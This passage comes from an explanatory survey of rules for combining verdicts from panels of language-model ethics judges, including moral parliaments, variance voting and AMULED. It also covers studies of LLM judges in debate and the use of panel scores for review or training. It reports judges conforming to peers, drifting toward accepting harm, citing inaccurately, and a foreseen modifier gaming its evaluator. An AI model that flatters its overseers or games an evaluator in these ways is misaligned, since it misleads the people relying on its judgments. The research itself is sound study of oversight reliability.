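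My Favourite Option instead recommends the action that is most likely to be permissible. Kira has 50% credence in views that permit the linguine, more than for either other dish. A majority vote applies the same rule with equal credence in every position, provided that a yes vote means "permissible according to this position". My Favourite Option avoids the problem of dividing theories, since ten versions of utilitarianism that agree count the same as one version with their combined credence. But it ignores how much is at stake according to each view. On the human-welfare view, giving up the pie means a small loss of pleasure, while on the others, choosing it involves the slaughter of an animal that matters or the violation of an absolute prohibition.

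Maximising expected choiceworthiness takes the stakes into account. *Choiceworthiness* is how strongly a theory favours an action. If *W*(*i*, *a*) is the choiceworthiness of action *a* according to theory *i*, the rule is to choose the action with the highest value of:

*c*(1) *W*(1, *a*) + *c*(2) *W*(2, *a*) + … + *c*(*k*) *W*(*k*, *a*)

Kira would probably order the curry, because it is the only dish that is not seriously wrong to order under any of the four views. The credence-weighted mean of a panel's scores has the same form as expected choiceworthiness, but choosing the option with the highest mean maximises expected choiceworthiness only if the judges' scores measure choiceworthiness in the same units.

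Newberry and Ord raise two objections to this rule. The first is that there is no accepted way to compare choiceworthiness across theories, a problem discussed in the next part of this section. The second is *fanaticism*, where a theory with very little credence controls the choice because it assigns enormous stakes. Someone with a tiny credence in the view that killing an insect is as bad as killing a person might have to organise their life around insects. A panel that limits scores to between 0 and 1 prevents this, because no judge can give a score large enough to reflect enormous stakes. However, the limit also means that a judge that has already given 0 to a privacy violation cannot give a lower score to a killing.

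### The moral parliament

Newberry and Ord prefer a moral parliament, which Nick Bostrom first suggested in 2006. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its credence, so Kira's parliament of 100 would have 40 delegates for human welfare, 30 for vertebrate welfare, 10 for animal welfare and 20 against pork. The delegates can trade votes across decisions, propose new options and agree on compromises before they vote.

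In Newberry and Ord's version, the delegates bargain as if a proportional lottery will decide the outcome, but the option with the most votes then wins. Expecting a lottery gives a majority a reason to negotiate, and counting votes at the end avoids the risk that an option with very little support wins by chance. The delegates must not know about the switch, which is possible because they are imaginary. Newberry and Ord expect Kira's parliament to choose the curry, since nobody strongly opposes it and many delegates strongly oppose the other dishes.

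In the triage case, suppose the consequentialist delegates give 0.8 to reading the records without consent, 0.75 to asking patients for consent first, and 0.3 to leaving the records unread. Under an ordinary majority vote, they could get their 0.8 option without conceding anything. Under a lottery with an 80% chance of reading the records without consent and a 20% chance of leaving them unread, their expected score is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70. Asking first would give them 0.75 for certain, so they have a reason to accept it. Averaging the scores might also favour asking first, but only if someone had already listed it as an option.

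A panel of separate judges that never bargain gets little of this benefit. If the judges vote and the option with the most votes wins, the procedure is plurality voting, which is majority voting when there are only two options.

Newberry and Ord argue that a parliament is better than expected choiceworthiness at finding compromises. Suppose two theories have equal credence and a common scale. Option A scores 10 on one theory and 1 on the other, option B scores 1 and 10, and option C scores 5 on both. A and B each have an expected choiceworthiness of 5.5 and C has 5, so C is not chosen. With unequal credences, C stays at 5 and either A or B rises above 5.5. Many people would still prefer C, because A and B are each barely tolerable on one of the theories. But a parliament would not necessarily choose C either. If delegates value a lottery by its average score, both sides would prefer an even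 lottery between A and B, worth 5.5, to a certain 5. They would settle on C only if they disliked risk or the parliament used a different bargaining rule.

Votes in a parliament can also form a cycle. Suppose three theories have equal credence. The first ranks A above B above C, the second B above C above A, and the third C above A above B. In votes on two options at a time, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two thirds of the delegates. A panel that compared three traffic plans in pairs could therefore have no overall winner, because each plan would lose to one of the others.

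Newberry and Ord agree that this is a serious theoretical defect. They add that a parliament deciding one question at a time can make a series of choices that is worse under every theory than another available series. If the parliament considered all future decisions together, delegates could trade concessions across them, but the problem would be too complicated to solve.

### Scores without a common scale

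A theory's scores can preserve all its preferences and still have arbitrary units. Ecoffet and Lehman give the example of one theory that measures choiceworthiness in "utils" and another in "micro-utils". The second theory's numbers are a million times larger for the same amount of value, so a weighted sum gives it far too much influence. Utilitarianism and deontology are harder to combine because there may be no exchange rate between well-being and broken duties. Some theories may not have numerical scores. The book *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), by William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, devotes separate chapters to theories that only rank options and to theories whose scores have no shared unit.

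Asking every judge for a number from 0 to 1 makes the scores look comparable, but it does not establish that they measure the same thing. A consequentialist judge might use 0.6 for a small gain in well-being, while a deontological judge might use it for a minor breach of duty that has an excuse.

Ecoffet and Lehman treat the problem as one of voting. Their principle of *proportional say* is that a theory's influence should depend on its credence, not on the scale of its scores. They apply it to a trolley problem in which an agent can do nothing, divert the trolley onto a track with two people, or stop it by pushing a large man in front of it. The utilitarian score counts everyone harmed. The deontological score counts only harm that the agent causes, and it penalises pushing more heavily than diverting. The raw scores below are Ecoffet and Lehman's, with the number of people on the main track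 set at ten.

| Option | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Utilitarian, normalised | Deontological, normalised | Average of normalised scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 | 0.83 | −1.37 | −0.27 |
| Divert the trolley | −2 | −1 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 | −1.41 | 0.98 | −0.21 |

With equal credences, the raw averages are −2.5 for pushing, −1.5 for diverting and −5 for doing nothing, so the agent diverts the trolley. If the utilitarian theory counted each harmed person as −1,000 instead of −1, its ranking of the options would stay the same, but the averages would be −502, −1,000.5 and −5,000, so the agent would push the man.

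*Variance voting* removes the effect of the units. It subtracts a theory's mean score from each of its scores and divides the result by their standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores typically lie from the mean:

normalised score = (score − mean) / standard deviation

The normalised utilitarian scores are the same whether each person counts as −1 or −1,000, so diverting the trolley wins either way. Diverting is a compromise, since it does not rank first under either theory.

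The result depends on which decisions the normalisation covers. With only two options, normalising within a single decision always gives a theory +1 for the option it ranks higher and −1 for the other, whether the difference is one bruise or a hundred deaths. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this by calculating the variance of a theory's scores in each situation the agent may encounter, then dividing the scores by the square root of the average variance. A theory then has more influence on decisions where its scores differ widely than on those where they are close. For a panel, this means collecting each judge's scores on many decisions before normalising any of them.

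Another weakness of variance voting is that adding an option both theories rank last can change the result. Ecoffet and Lehman demonstrate this by adding a "doomsday" option to a simpler trolley problem, in which diverting the trolley harms one person and doing nothing harms, for example, ten. The utilitarian scores are −1 for diverting, −10 for doing nothing and −300 for doomsday. The deontological scores are −1, 0 and −10. Without doomsday, normalising within this one decision makes the two theories equally strong, so the agent diverts the trolley if it has more than 50% credence in utilitarianism. With doomsday, the required credence rises to about 77%, because the extra option stretches the utilitarian scale more than the deontological one. After normalising, the utilitarian gap between diverting and doing nothing therefore shrinks more than the deontological gap. A panel's designer could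 shift the result in the same way by adding an absurd alternative to the case description.

Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem limits how far anyone can fix this. If a rule does not involve chance, never picks an option that every theory considers worse than another, and is never affected by irrelevant alternatives, then a single theory must dictate every outcome. Variance voting never picks an option that every theory considers worse than another, so irrelevant alternatives must sometimes affect its choice.

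Ecoffet and Lehman's other method, *Nash voting*, gives each theory an equal budget to spend on votes for or against actions, and multiplies the votes by the theory's credence. In their experiments, the doomsday option did not affect it. However, when there was only one decision, each theory did best by spending its whole budget, so the theory with more credence won regardless of the stakes. In the three-option trolley problem, the agent almost never chose to divert the trolley, even when the credences were nearly equal. When the budgets had to cover two decisions with unknown future stakes, the theories began to save votes for the more serious one.

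### Borrowing credences from philosophers

The earlier model by Takeshita and colleagues illustrates the full procedure. It first merges any theories whose scores are comparable. For theories that only rank the options, it uses a modified Borda count, which scores each option by the number of options below it minus the number above it. With three options and no ties, the scores are 2, 0 and −2. It then divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation, multiplies them by the credence in the theory, and adds up the results.

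The equal credences are loosely based on the survey that found philosophers almost evenly divided between consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. The survey figures do not cover care ethics or social justice separately, so they could not provide the weights for a five-position panel like AMULED's. The share of experts who support a theory is also a questionable measure of how likely it is to be correct.

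Bogosian recommended normalising each theory's scores over a broad, representative set of actions, so that the scores would show whether a choice was important by that theory's standards. Takeshita and colleagues found such a set hard to choose and instead normalised over the options being compared, which loses this information.

A ranking also cannot show whether the best option is acceptable. Two of the three philosophy students who tested the model said they would rather have a single answer to a single question than a ranking. One reason they gave was that people care only about how each option rates on its own. A panel reviewing an automated decision usually has to judge whether that decision is acceptable.

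Another way to avoid the problem of scale is to discard the size of each score. In *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2025), simulated agents gather berries in a society where some have access to more than others. After each action, the agent checks for changes in total well-being (utilitarianism), the well-being of the worst-off agent (maximin) and equality between agents (egalitarianism). Each check produces a signal that the outcome improved, worsened or stayed the same, and the agent adds the mean of the three signals to its reward.

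Societies trained this way had slightly less inequality than purely egalitarian ones, with a Gini index of 0.37 compared with 0.38 (0 is perfect equality). They also collected slightly more berries than purely utilitarian ones, 78.6 compared with 77.1. Woodgate and Ajmeri call the results preliminary and report no margins of error, so these small differences may be due to chance. The signals came from formulas rather than language models. Woodgate and Ajmeri also suggest a veto or the most common signal as alternatives to the mean, but give no results for either.

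### How AMULED combines beliefs

AMULED uses a more elaborate rule, which Dubey and colleagues took from F. Xiao's 2019 method for combining readings from several sensors. The rule gives more weight to judges that agree with the others, then merges the beliefs using Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical framework for combining evidence.

The method works on probabilities, so applying it to the triage case means treating a score of 0.8 as a belief of 0.8 that the decision is acceptable and 0.2 that it is unacceptable. Here are the steps from the paper's appendix, with natural logarithms:

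1. Measure how uncertain each judge is. The entropy of a judge's beliefs *p*, written *H*(*p*), is the sum of −*p*(*j*) ln *p*(*j*) over the options *j*. It is 0 for a judge that is certain and highest for one that is evenly divided.
2. Measure the divergence between each pair of judges: *H*((*p* + *q*)/2) − *H*(*p*)/2 − *H*(*q*)/2. For the consequentialist and deontological judges, this is 0.688 − 0.250 − 0.163 = 0.275. For the care and justice judges, who gave the same score, it is 0.
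3. Average each judge's divergence from the other four.
4. Calculate each judge's credibility by taking 1 divided by its average divergence, then rescaling these figures to add up to 1.
5. Calculate each judge's "information volume", *e* to the power of its entropy.
6. Multiply credibility by information volume and rescale the products to add up to 1. These are the final weights.
7. Take the weighted average of the judges' beliefs.
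8. Combine this average with itself *k* − 1 times using Dempster's rule, where *k* is the number of judges.

| Judge | Score | Average divergence | Credibility | Information volume | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | 0.8 | 0.083 | 0.151 | 1.65 | 0.135 |
| Virtue | 0.7 | 0.056 | 0.224 | 1.84 | 0.223 |
| Care | 0.6 | 0.045 | 0.280 | 1.96 | 0.297 |
| Justice | 0.6 | 0.045 | 0.280 | 1.96 | 0.297 |
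| Deontological | 0.1 | 0.194 | 0.064 | 1.38 | 0.048 |

The deontological judge's weight falls from an equal share of 0.2 to less than 0.05, mostly because it disagrees with the others. The information volume lowers it further, because the method gives less weight to judges with low entropy, which are the confident ones. Dubey and colleagues explain that this step prevents some evidence from getting no weight, but here it favours the two judges at 0.6 over those with more decisive scores. The weighted average is 0.625, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary mean.

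Dempster's rule, in the form AMULED needs, multiplies two sets of beliefs option by option, discards the combinations that contradict each other, and rescales the rest to sum to 1. If two witnesses each have a belief of 0.56 that the decision is acceptable, the product for "acceptable" is 0.56² = 0.3136 and the product for "unacceptable" is 0.44² = 0.1936. The combined belief is 0.3136 / (0.3136 + 0.1936) = 0.62. The increase from 0.56 to 0.62 makes sense if the witnesses have independent evidence, because each then supports the other.

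In AMULED, however, there is only one witness. The appendix states explicitly that the method combines the weighted average with itself until it has counted the average *k* times. For two options and an average belief of *p*, the result is:

*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

With equal weights, five copies of the triage panel's average of 0.56 produce this sequence:

| Copies of the average | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
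|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined belief | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.77 |

The belief rises from 0.56 to 0.77 without any new evidence. With AMULED's own weights, it rises from 0.625 to 0.93. A panel of 21 judges with the same average of 0.56 would reach 0.99. An average below 0.5 would move toward 0 in the same way.

Dubey and colleagues describe the repetition as an approximation to combining all the original beliefs. Combining the five original scores directly with Dempster's rule would give 0.70, so the approximation isn't close in this example. The direct method also assumes independent evidence, which five prompts to one model do not provide.

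The repetition never changes which action ranks highest, so it would be harmless if AMULED used only the ranking. But AMULED uses the combined beliefs as rewards, and the size of a reward affects what a robot learns. The repetition turns a modest preference for one move into a strong one. For example, if the weighted averages for four moves were 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the rewards would be about 0.79, 0.19, 0.02 and 0.001.

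### Are ethical theories like sensors?

Dubey and colleagues defend the method by comparing ethical theories to sensors, which give useful but uncertain readings that can conflict. They argue that votes and averages work best when the judges largely agree, and that conflicts need a more nuanced method.

Giving less weight to an outlier makes sense when all the sensors measure the same thing. If four thermometers in a room read about 20°C and a fifth reads 45°C, the fifth is probably broken. But normal readings on four thermometers are no reason to discount a gas detector's alarm. A panel includes a deontological judge partly because it may detect a rights violation that the other positions treat as minor. In the triage case, AMULED's rule reduces the deontological objection to less than 5% of the total weight.

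A stronger objection can even make the combined result more favourable:

| Deontological score | Ordinary mean | AMULED's weighted average | AMULED's final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.621 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.625 | 0.93 |
| 0.0 | 0.54 | 0.634 | 0.94 |

As the deontological judge's score falls from 0.3 to 0, the judge moves further from the others and becomes more certain. Both changes reduce its weight, in this example by enough that the combined score rises even though the judge's own score has fallen. This is a serious fault in a rule for ethical evaluation, because a judge that finds a grave wrong should not make approval more likely.

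The weights also depend on which other judges are on the panel. If the designer replaced three of the other judges with deontologists that all gave scores near 0.1, the consequentialist would become the outlier. The calculation does not use the credence in each theory.

An outlying judge may still be wrong. The deontological judge might have given 0.1 because it mistakenly thought the tool was selling the records to advertisers. Discounting its verdict would then be reasonable, but the divergence formula uses only the scores, which would be the same whether or not the judge had misread the case. The judge's answers to factual questions about the case would be better evidence of a misreading.

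The sensor comparison fits better when several models apply the same position. If three models judge as deontologists and one scores a decision very differently, the designer has some reason to suspect a misreading or a different use of the scale. A designer could first combine the models within each position, perhaps using the median so that one odd score has little effect. The designer could then combine the positions using their credences or a veto. Dubey and colleagues acknowledge that their method may make some ethical tensions less transparent, and they suggest tracking each moral perspective's influence in future work.

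### When to report the disagreement

Very different patterns of verdicts can produce the same single number. All three panels below have a mean of 0.56, and five equal-weight copies of that mean would give each panel a combined belief of 0.77.

| Scores | Standard deviation | Lowest score | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58, 0.57, 0.56, 0.55, 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.54 | Every judge is unsure |
| 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.1 | One judge objects strongly |
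| 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.1 | The panel has two opposed camps |

If every judge returns an uncertain verdict, the case description may lack an important fact, or the benefits and harms may be closely balanced. If only one judge objects, someone should find out why. A split into two opposed groups suggests that the answer depends on which positions deserve more credence, which a more precise average would not help determine.

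The standard deviation of the scores is a simple measure of spread, but it means little unless it is well above the variation in one judge's repeated answers to the same prompt. Differences in how the judges use the scale can also inflate it.

When judges assign probabilities to several actions, AMULED's divergence is more convenient because it compares all the probabilities at once. In the triage case, the divergence averages 0.084 across all ten pairs of judges, and the four pairs that include the deontological judge account for 92% of the total. AMULED uses these figures to discount the outlier, but a designer could use them to show reviewers where the judges disagree.

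Reporting one number is reasonable when the spread is small and every plausible rule leads to the same decision. When majority rule would accept a decision that a veto rule would block, as in the triage case, choosing the rule is a moral choice, and reporting a single number hides who made it. A designer training a robot has to make that choice anyway, because training needs a definite reward for each action. A person reviewing the triage tool can instead consider the mean of 0.56, the standard deviation of 0.24, and the deontological judge's objection that the patients never consented.

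## Letting the judges discuss the case

In the triage example, the deontological judge objected that the patients had never consented, but the other four judges gave their scores without seeing that objection. A designer could show it to them and ask for new verdicts. Their scores might then fall because they had overlooked consent, which would be an improvement, or merely because language models tend to move toward opinions in their prompts. The designer could not tell which had happened from the new scores alone.

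If judges discuss a case instead of simply voting, the designer has to decide whether they see one another's scores, reasons or both, how many rounds they get, and who speaks first. When judges take turns, each one after the first reads the earlier opinions before giving its own. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) describes debates of this kind, in which Gemini, Claude and GPT models discussed moral dilemmas in different speaking orders. Few of the three-way debates ended without a consensus. Debates like these would leave little disagreement for a designer who relies on it to trigger escalation.

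The designer also has to decide whether each judge gives its final verdict in private. A secret ballot frees people from the pressure of an audience, but a language model's private verdict is less independent than it seems, because the model usually writes it with the whole discussion still in its prompt.

### Revising proposals in turn

*Automated Parliaments* (Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler, 2023) proposed an early design that used discussion to write a better answer rather than to reach a verdict. It is a version of the moral parliament with language models as delegates. Each delegate has a generator that writes an answer that fits its moral theory, a modifier that rewrites other delegates' answers, and an evaluator that scores answers from 0 to 1 for how well they fit that theory. The answers pass around the circle of delegates until every modifier has revised every answer except its own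 delegate's. The evaluators then score the finished answers, and the one with the highest credence-weighted total wins.

The paper illustrates this with twenty people on a desert island who must share limited food. The deontologist proposes equal shares. The utilitarian changes this to shares based on the calories each person claims to need, and the virtue ethicist adds that nobody should lie about their needs. The result is a plausible compromise, but it drops the equal shares that were the point of the first proposal.

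Training would reward a modifier for satisfying its own evaluator and the other evaluators. The modifier would earn a bonus for producing the winning answer only if its own theory's score passed a threshold, to keep it from becoming a "people pleaser". Ouwerx and colleagues foresaw that a modifier might cheat by deleting an answer and starting again, or by adding a sentence that calls the previous answer immoral.

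They never tested this revision stage, as their only experiment concerned the evaluators' scores. One useful feature of the design is that the delegates revise the proposals together but score them separately. At the Bologna crossing, such a system might suggest a shorter extension with a warning for the pedestrian, but it would still need to score the original 12-second extension to determine whether that decision was acceptable.

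### Two debates about ventilators

In *Simulating Ethics*, Zohny (2025) ran discussions between judges with different normative positions. His system, ADEPT, gave OpenAI's o3 a separate prompt for each judge. The prompt set out the judge's central principle, typical questions, decision criteria and the arguments it should avoid. Each judge made an opening statement, wrote a rebuttal and voted in a secret ballot.

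In the test case, an English health system expects 58 patients who are eligible for ventilators but has only 32 machines. The judges chose between four policies:

- **Reassessment:** give ventilators to the patients most likely to survive, reassess them every 48 hours, and move a ventilator to someone else if a patient gets worse.
- **Lottery:** rank patients by their chance of survival and settle ties for the last ventilator with a lottery that favours people from deprived areas and health workers.
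- **No withdrawal:** allocate by the initial chance of survival and never take a ventilator away to give it to another patient.
- **Essential workers:** follow the reassessment policy, with extra points for essential workers.

Zohny held the debate twice, replacing two of the six judges the second time.

| Judge | First debate | Second debate |
|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | Lottery | Lottery |
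| Intensive-care nurse | Reassessment | Lottery |
| Consequentialist | Reassessment | Lottery |
| Virtue ethicist | Lottery | No withdrawal |
| Catholic bioethicist | Lottery | Absent |
| Care ethicist | Lottery | Absent |
| Deontologist | Absent | No withdrawal |
| Legal arbiter | Absent | Lottery |

The lottery won by four votes to two in both debates, but with different supporters. According to the paper's abstract, the new members changed the final positions of all four judges who stayed. The vote tables show only three changes, because the disability-rights advocate chose the lottery both times.

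The new members' arguments plausibly caused the change in votes. The legal arbiter claimed that no English authority supports withdrawing a ventilator solely to give it to someone else. In the second debate, the consequentialist added lawsuits, lost public trust and harm to staff to its calculation, and the nurse objected to removing a ventilator for another patient's benefit. But Zohny ran each panel only once, at a setting that makes o3's answers vary, and took no vote before the discussion. Some votes might have changed even if he had just repeated the first debate.

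The transcripts contain evidence for and against discussion. The disability-rights advocate argued that the survival scores might be flawed because researchers had validated them on people without disabilities. The nurse proposed a compromise with a trial period of five to seven days on a ventilator, but nobody could vote for it because the ballot was limited to the four original policies. Discussion also introduced false information, including inaccurate citations from the care ethicist. Zohny could not tell where the consequentialist's new figures came from and described its reasoning as "adaptively convenient".

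Several judges may also have misread the lottery policy in the same way. They praised it for ruling out the withdrawal of ventilators, but its text in the paper's appendix does not mention withdrawal. They may have inferred a ban from the contrast with the other policies. Zohny does not report any judge questioning this reading.

### Copies of one model become more utilitarian

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) studied discussion without assigned positions. They tested GPT-4.1 and five open models: Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ. In the solo condition, one model wrote an argument and rated an action from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model discussed the action for six rounds. The researchers prompted the copies to seek a consensus and to change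 their opinions if the arguments warranted it. Each copy then wrote a private reflection and gave a final rating.

The main set of dilemmas was about whether it is acceptable to harm one person to benefit a larger number of people. In personal dilemmas, someone causes the harm directly, for example by pushing a person to their death to save five others. In impersonal ones, the harm is less direct, as when someone flips a switch.

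On personal dilemmas, discussion raised the log-odds of a higher rating by 0.594. This multiplies the odds that a rating exceeds any given point on the scale by *e*^0.594, or about 1.8. If a solo model rated an action above 4 in 30% of cases, models in a group would do so in about 44%. Pairs and groups of three did not differ significantly. Discussion did not significantly change ratings on impersonal dilemmas. This may be reassuring for panels that review traffic lights or triage rankings, since those decisions rarely involve direct physical harm.

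In a sample discussion, two copies of the model considered a case in which an enemy doctor threatens to take both of a parent's children unless the parent hands over one for a fatal experiment. The first copy gave choosing a child a rating of 2, and the second gave it a 3. By the sixth round both gave it a 6, and one raised its rating to 7 in private. The copies mentioned coercion early on, but most later messages praised and repeated earlier ones. The ratings kept rising even though the discussion uncovered no new facts about the case.

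People also become more utilitarian in groups. Keshmirian and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Marta Rokosz and colleagues traced this to greater sensitivity to consequences, rather than weaker respect for norms or less reluctance to act. Other researchers have suggested that it happens because groups reduce stress or because members feel more connected to each other.

To look for the cause in language models, Keshmirian and colleagues used a scale that separates two parts of utilitarian thinking: acceptance of harming someone as a means to a good result, and equal concern for everyone. The table gives the changes from solo to group in log-odds, with "n.s." marking those that were not statistically significant.

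| Model | Overall utilitarian shift | Acceptance of harm as a means | Equal concern for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.65 | 3.35 | −0.27 (n.s.) |
| Qwen3 | 1.23 | −0.43 (n.s.) | 0.12 (n.s.) |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.80 | 1.63 | −5.36 |
| QwQ | 0.69 | 2.61 | −0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.68 | 1.43 | −0.23 (n.s.) |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.57 (groups of three only) | 1.67 | −1.15 |

The paper reports that equal concern rose across the models as a whole and suggests greater impartiality as one cause of the shift. This is hard to reconcile with its table, where five of the six estimates are negative. Greater acceptance of harm fits the figures better for every model except Qwen3.

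A second questionnaire, which varied whether an action broke a norm and whether it had the best outcome, suggested that the causes differed between models. GPT-4.1 groups became more willing to break a norm when that led to the best outcome. Llama groups also became more favourable to some decisions with the worst outcomes. With all models combined, the only significant shift was for actions that respected the norm and had the best outcome, which is closer to the human pattern.

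The direction of the shift also depended on the dilemma. On another set of questions, discussion made Qwen3 and QwQ more accepting of harmful actions and Qwen2.5 less accepting. So a designer could not correct for the shift by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of having a partner, because solo models gave one answer while models in groups wrote for six rounds under an instruction to agree. A solo model that reflected for six rounds might also have shifted. Keshmirian and colleagues suggest assigning initial positions to the group's members in future work, which would bring the experiment closer to an ethics panel.

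### Pressure from other judges

Newer experiments control how many other judges disagree. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, had a model answer moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale, read arguments from three other copies of itself, and answer again. The researchers assigned the other copies' positions, so that each was either an ally or an opponent. They used 78 dilemmas and seven models, and measured the change in the probability that the model gave to its initial answer. These are the results for four of the models:

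| Model | Three allies | One ally, two opponents | Three opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.13 | +0.27 | −0.15 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | +0.17 | +0.31 | −0.13 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +0.32 | +0.39 | +0.25 |
| Phi-4 | +0.25 | −0.09 | −0.36 |

Phi-4 lost confidence steadily as opposition grew. The other three were most confident when they had one ally against a majority, and two of them lost confidence only when everyone disagreed with them. Against three opponents, the five more capable models gave their initial answer a probability below 50% in 41.5% of trials, compared with 91.5% for Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5.

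The lone deontological judge in the triage case would face four opponents. Adding a second deontological judge, ideally on a different model, might help keep the objection from being dropped during discussion. This needs testing, because the judges in Wang and Koch's experiment had no ethical theory to defend.

Models can also conform when the others give no arguments. *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, 2026) tested six small open models on six datasets, including everyday moral questions from the Hendrycks collection. Each model judged an item alone, then again after reading one line from each of six invented peers, who either abstained or all gave the wrong answer. The table shows how often the models objected to acceptable items.

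| Condition | Average judge | Majority of six judges |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 36.4% | 21.6% |
| All peers abstain | 56.5% | 43.0% |
| All peers give the wrong answer | 87.5% | 100% |

Majority voting reduced false objections when the judges answered alone, but made them universal after the misleading message. On the moral questions, the majority's rate of false objections rose from 52.8% when peers abstained to 100%.

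The models followed 75.3% of pushes toward "unsafe" but only 16.8% of pushes toward "safe". Pressure therefore mostly made this panel stricter, whereas discussion made the groups of Keshmirian and colleagues more lenient about harm. The tasks and models differed, so a designer would have to measure the direction of the bias on their own panel. Pressure had little effect on Qwen2.5-32B, the largest of the six models, and a smaller test found that commercial models varied widely in susceptibility.

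Telling judges to resist the group can also make them reject good corrections. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tested 23 open models on factual questions. When the group unanimously gave a wrong answer, the models abandoned their own correct answers on 22.8% of multiple-choice questions. Instructions to resist reduced this, but also made the models reject the group when it was right. According to the paper, this happens because a model with only its own answer and the group's answer has no basis for telling good corrections from bad ones. Giving judges evidence they can check might help them tell the difference.

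### What discussion is good for

Some of the best evidence that discussion helps comes from a reasoning task with correct answers. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026), each model started from the answer a real person had given before a group discussion. Accuracy improved in 41% of the human groups, 60.7% of the groups of ordinary chat models and 85.3% of the groups of reasoning models. The models also reached full consensus far more often than the human groups, which did so 24% of the time, so agreement among the models was a poor guide to how a human group would have ended up.

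On an ethics panel, discussion is most promising for factual questions, such as whether a case description leaves out an affected person. One judge may notice something the others missed, and someone can check it against the system's record. If discussion changes how much weight the judges give to consent, the change is harder to assess because no record can confirm that the new weight is better. The panel may also have lost the disagreement it was meant to reveal. Even before the judges discuss a case, their errors are likely to overlap, as Kohli found.

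### Recording verdicts before and after

A designer can keep the independent verdicts and still benefit from discussion, because saving the first set costs almost nothing. One possible procedure is as follows:

1. Ask each judge separately for the relevant facts, a score and a reason. Save the answers before any judge sees another's.
2. Share the facts and reasons, but leave out the scores, the vote count and the names of the models. Ask the judges to point out missing facts, errors and alternatives.
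3. Have all the judges write at the same time in each round. If they must take turns, repeat the discussion in different orders.
4. Check any new factual claim against the system's record or another reliable source.
5. Ask each judge for a second private verdict from its original normative position, and for the fact or argument that changed its answer.
6. As a control, ask another copy of each judge the same question twice without any discussion.
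7. Report both sets of verdicts, with the changes for each judge and the changes in the control.

Asking the judges to score the case again without a discussion is an important control, because Hu and Qu's judges became stricter even when their peers abstained. If scores rise by 0.10 after a discussion and by 0.06 after asking again without one, the discussion probably accounts for only about 0.04 of the rise.

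The designer should also decide whether to remind judges of their first verdicts, because a reminder could make a judge stick to a verdict that it would otherwise correct. Wang and Koch put answers that a model did not favour into its prompt and varied the stated source. GPT-4o adopted these answers in 91% of trials when the prompt described them as its own earlier answers, but in only 17% when the prompt attributed them to another AI. Newer models adopted 12% to 42% of the answers described as their own.

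Suppose the triage panel's scores are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 before discussion, and 0.8, 0.7, 0.65, 0.65 and 0.5 after it. The mean rises from 0.56 to 0.66, the standard deviation falls from 0.24 to 0.10, and a rule that vetoes any decision with a score below 0.2 no longer blocks this one. Almost all of this comes from the deontological judge, whose score rose from 0.1 to 0.5, so its reason for changing is critical.

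If that judge's new response cites only the strong case the other four made for accuracy, the judge may have abandoned its position, and the original objection should stay in the result. If the response includes a claim that patients agreed to this use of their records when they registered, someone should look for the consent forms. If the forms exist, the designer can add them to the case description and give the corrected case to new copies of all five judges that have not seen the discussion, which is impossible with a human committee. The new verdicts would take account of the missing fact without being influenced by the other judges' opinions.

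## Using the result to flag decisions or train a system

The hospital in the triage example could use its panel's result in three ways. Staff could read it the next day while reviewing what the tool did, the tool could wait for it before acting, or engineers could turn it into a reward for training the next version.

The most serious kind of error depends on how the result is used. If the panel flags decisions for review after they take effect, a false alarm wastes a few minutes of someone's time, but if the panel misses an objection, probably nobody will ever look at the decision. If it checks decisions before they take effect, a false alarm also delays a good decision. In training, random errors partly cancel out over thousands of rewards, but the system learns to repeat consistent errors.

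### Reviewing decisions afterwards

Suppose a traffic system makes 10,000 decisions a day and 1% of them are objectionable. The panel flags 80% of the objectionable decisions and 5% of the acceptable ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectionable | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Acceptable | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Reviewers receive 575 flagged cases a day, of which only 80, or 14%, are correctly flagged. At five minutes per case, reviewing them takes about 48 hours of work a day, most of it spent on decisions with nothing wrong.

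Only 14% of the panel's flags are correct because acceptable decisions outnumber objectionable ones by 99 to 1. If the panel caught every objectionable decision but still flagged 5% of the acceptable ones, only 17% of its flags would be correct. Cutting the original panel's false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise the share of correct flags to 45%. A test with equal numbers of acceptable and objectionable decisions would not reveal the problem, because 94% of the original panel's flags would be correct.

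The 20 missed decisions are harder to find. If reviewers also checked 100 randomly chosen unflagged decisions a day, they would find a missed one only about every five days. Without such a sample, though, the operator can't tell whether the panel catches 80% of objectionable decisions or 30%.

### Escalation thresholds

The operator can catch more bad decisions, but with more false alarms, by raising the score below which a decision goes to a person. Lowering that score has the opposite effect. The detection and false-alarm rates in this table are invented.

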